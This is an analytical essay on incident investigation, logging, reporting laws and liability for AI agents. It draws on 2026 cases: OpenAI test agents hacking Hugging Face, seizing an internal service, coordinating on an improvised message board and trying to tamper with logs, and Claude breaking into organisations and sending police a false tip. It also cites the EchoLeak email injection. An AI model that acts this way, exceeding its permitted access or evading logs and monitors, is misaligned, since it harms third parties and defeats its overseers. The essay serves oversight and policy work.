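Finding out that an agent did something harmful is usually easier than finding out why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that investigators in aviation and other industries use to reconstruct the chain of causes behind an accident. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups, which the Lisbon trip can illustrate. Suppose the traveller allowed her agent to spend up to 300 euros and it bought a ticket for 3,000.

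- A system factor is a flaw in how someone trained or built the agent. The scaffold may have failed to enforce the spending limit.
- A contextual factor comes from the task or its surroundings. A travel website may have contained hidden text instructing agents to buy the most expensive ticket.
- A cognitive error is a visible mistake in the agent's handling of the task, such as misreading the price. Ezell and colleagues use the term for what the agent does and do not assume that it thinks like a person.

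The bank statement would be the same under all three explanations, but each might lead a court to a different defendant: the company that wrote the scaffold, the owner of the website or the developer of the model.

Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information into every incident report and keeping the more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Type of record | In the incident report | Kept and shared on request |
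|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the scaffold, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System documents | Exact version, public documentation, settings needed to repeat the run | Training methods and data, a history of changes, access to the model in serious cases |
| Tools | What each tool is, what it can do and whether it needs a login | What the agent did with it, what came back and how the agent got access |

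Existing public databases contain little of the evidence needed to explain why an AI system failed, because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker's email extract confidential data. Public accounts explain what could happen but not why the model would have obeyed the email. Investigators would need its logs, its written reasoning and the documentation of its defences to find out. They would also need sound methods for analysing those records, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still nascent in AI safety. It also warns that collecting reports does not in itself reduce risk.

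The lighter alternative therefore still requires somebody to log what agents do, in as much detail as an agent ban would. Complete logs belong on the fourth step of the intrusiveness scale, which covers the content of prompts and transcripts, but investigators would open fewer of them than inspectors enforcing a ban. In the earlier example of a provider with 100,000 customers, screening for forbidden agents sent inspectors to 3,870 of them. If one customer in 1,000 had an incident worth investigating each year, investigators would open the records of 100.

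The other 99,900 customers would still have their records stored, and a hacker might steal them or a later government might find a new use for them. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins. Agents that handle money or have access to a user's accounts might justify longer storage from the start. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible where a customer has zero data retention, and suggest that providers offer it only to customers who meet strict criteria.

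A law requiring providers to keep everyone's transcripts might fail in Europe for the same reason the rules on telephone records did. A liability rule could be easier to defend because it gives companies a reason to keep records but lets them decide which ones.

### How two companies traced the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The incident shows how an investigation can work when both sides keep good records, and how long a developer can overlook what its own agents are doing. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

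| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI's responders to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down; evaluations resumed two days later |
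| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion by AI agents |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to a new investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company |

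Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security data. The company reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

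OpenAI and Hugging Face established who was responsible by comparing security records from the systems involved, which matched in three ways. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because it knew an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face also found the hostname of one of OpenAI's computers during its investigation, as well as an outside account that OpenAI had traced to its agents. The companies did not have to search ordinary users' conversations.

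Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face combined its own platform's logs with logs recovered from an outside computer the agents were using. It had AI agents analyse the records, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own hardware. An authority that investigates such incidents would need a model it can run itself and people who know how to check the model's conclusions.

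Outsiders also examined OpenAI's side, working on the company's premises for six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. Two of them work for METR, which had already called for independent root-cause investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI had agreed to this investigation, but a less cooperative company might have refused.

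Logs also need protection from the agents they describe. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, says the agents tried to tamper with logs. An investigator cannot simply trust a record the agent could edit, which is another reason to store logs somewhere the agent cannot reach.

Waiting for harm delayed detection in this case. OpenAI already had software that read agents' written reasoning for misconduct, but had not been running it on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software's current version would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring continuously inspects content, but only from one company's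 experiments, not from people's private lives.

The legal consequences are less clear than the facts. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The act's central offences require that someone broke into a computer knowingly or intentionally, which would be hard to prove about staff who did not direct the attack. In a civil claim, strict liability would avoid this problem because Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses.

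Liability still depends on someone bringing a claim. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of its role included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. Companies that depend on AI developers as partners or suppliers may prefer a quiet settlement to a lawsuit, and other victims would then learn little from the case.

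### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic found most of its incidents by searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30 it announced that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, which it had discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three had not noticed, according to the headline of another article (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Without the developer's records, those two might never have known they had anything to claim for.

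All the cases found in a broader search came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment mistakenly gave it to them. Ezell and colleagues' framework is meant to identify this kind of cause, because it points to the test's design and to a second company. Under joint and several liability, a victim would not have needed to know about the partner to sue Anthropic.

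Opening records "for cause" can lead to a broad search, as the number of transcripts shows, because a company or an authority that knows of one incident will want to look for others like it. If an authority ordered a search of that size through customers' conversations, the search could affect more people than routine screening of a small sample. A law would have to limit how far investigators could search beyond the original incident, and perhaps require software to do the first reading.

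In October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on less serious cases in which Claude had taken actions it should not have, such as submitting forms on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. The report describes the real-world impact as minimal and says that the company notified each agency involved. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons, but without the names outsiders have to rely on the company's own assessment of the harm.

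One of the agencies, the Philadelphia police, came forward. On July 18, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, though the tip had been marked as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

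The police had the form, but the explanation came from Anthropic, which knew which model had sent it and what task it was doing. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, that explanation might have been lost. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic keeps customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer only when it detects a violation or the law requires it. By day 81, a log kept for the default period would have been gone for seven weeks. Investigators can therefore open a log for cause only if someone finds the cause before the log is deleted.

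A liability rule would hardly have affected this case. A false tip that nobody acts on could waste detectives' time or distress a family, but a court could not easily measure the loss. An agent that sent thousands of false tips would do real damage, yet each agency that received one would have little reason to sue.

### Deadlines that start after discovery

Reporting laws are meant to alert authorities to such incidents even if no victim complains. They apply to model developers and barely cover the customers who run most agents.

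| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours after learning of the incident |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |

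New York's reporting deadline is a fifth of California's, but both start only when the developer knows of an incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public the day after it connected the attack to its own agents, well within either limit. Most of the delay came earlier, before its staff recognised what they were seeing. A shorter deadline would not have helped. It could even make things slightly worse if companies learned that they could report less by looking less.

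The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because a disruption must be irreversible to count, a power cut that engineers repair within hours doesn't qualify unless it also causes one of the other harms. Near misses don't qualify either. The OECD uses a separate term, AI hazard, for an event that could plausibly have led to harm, and Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to cover hazards as well.

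The attack on Hugging Face may or may not have met the European definition. Agents took credentials and some internal data, and the company had to rebuild parts of its systems, but someone would have to decide whether that was serious harm to property. The false police tip almost certainly would not have qualified.

California's definition has similar gaps. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack hurt nobody and began during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition covers it.

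These laws deliberately focus on catastrophes, which keeps the burden on companies low. But they are too narrow to provide enough evidence about agents, because little goes wrong in most of the events that might warn an authority of a catastrophe. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason. A similar duty for AI developers would require no access to customers' records beyond those the companies already examine.

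### What the new European product law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from a defective agent without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also eases the problem of evidence that Aguirre's scheme addresses. Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss. If they present a plausible case, however, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can make a similar presumption if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer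 that keeps no logs is therefore in a weak position, but nobody inspects a developer's logs until there is a plausible claim.

More than one company may be jointly and severally liable, as in Aguirre's scheme. A business that substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer. This rule could cover a company that turns an ordinary model into an agent, which would help because autonomy is often added late.

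But the directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. The traveller could claim if her agent deleted her family photographs, but not if it only bought the wrong ticket, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. For that, she would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

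None of the 2026 incidents would have led to an obvious claim under the directive. Hugging Face is a company, its losses were professional, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never put on the market. The police suffered none of the kinds of damage the directive lists. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover a hobbyist who published a scaffold. It protects consumers from faulty products and is no stricter for more autonomous agents.

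### When the threat of paying is too weak

Liability works in advance only if the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. A developer that cares only about money will take a precaution if the precaution costs less than

Δp × q × min(H, A),

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of harm, q is the chance that a victim notices the harm, traces it to the developer and wins, H is the size of the harm and A is what the developer can afford to pay.

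Suppose that an agent could cause $100 billion of damage, and that a safety measure would cut the yearly probability from 1% to 0.5%. The measure is worth $500 million a year to society. If the developer has $10 billion and a 50% chance of being held responsible, the measure saves it only

0.005 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $25 million.

It would spend at most a twentieth of what the measure is worth. The same measure would be worth $125 to someone with $50,000 in savings who runs an open-weight model at home. These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate how inability to pay and difficulty of tracing multiply each other's effects.

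Governments could raise A by making developers buy insurance or deposit money in advance. Insurers would want to understand the risk, and might demand audits, logs or limits on autonomy before offering cover. They would have a commercial reason not to ask for more than they need. But no insurer could cover the largest harms. Requiring everyone who runs an agent at home to buy insurance would also raise the same problem as the ban, because somebody would have to find the people without it.

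Raising q is harder. The companies traced the July attack quickly because OpenAI had kept the agents' files and volunteered what it found. An agent running on a stolen account or a private computer might be traceable only to someone else's credential. Harm may also come from several agents at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when organisations' agents interact, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach. If two companies' agents together drive up a price, each log may show an agent following reasonable instructions. Joint and several liability would let a victim sue either company, but the victim would still have to show that the agents caused the loss, and might need both logs to do so.

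Underreporting lowers q as well. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into did not notice, so in a system that relied only on complaints, Anthropic's expected liability to them would have been close to zero. Anthropic disclosed the cases anyway. A company facing strict liability for each disclosure might be less willing to search 141,000 evaluation runs for more cases. Lawmakers could counter this by reducing damages for companies that report promptly, or by adding penalties for concealment, which whistleblowers could expose.

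For frauds, wasted purchases and most break-ins, these weaknesses may be tolerable. The victims usually notice, money can repair much of the damage, and even imperfect liability gives large developers a reason to be careful. The weaknesses are harder to accept when the harm is irreversible. If an agent helped to release a dangerous pathogen, compensation would come too late for the people who died, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court left to award it. Liability might still deter companies that believed the risk was real, but those that caused a catastrophe would usually not have been among them.

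Aguirre values liability because legislators could clarify it quickly, while regulation takes time, but he writes that it is ultimately "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk". For the most capable systems, he would add licences, audits and safety guarantees that developers must provide before building or releasing them. He would also let judges halt training or operation that endangers the public. A judge can do this only if someone brings evidence before the harm occurs, so the most dangerous agents would have to be monitored in advance, at least inside the companies that build them.
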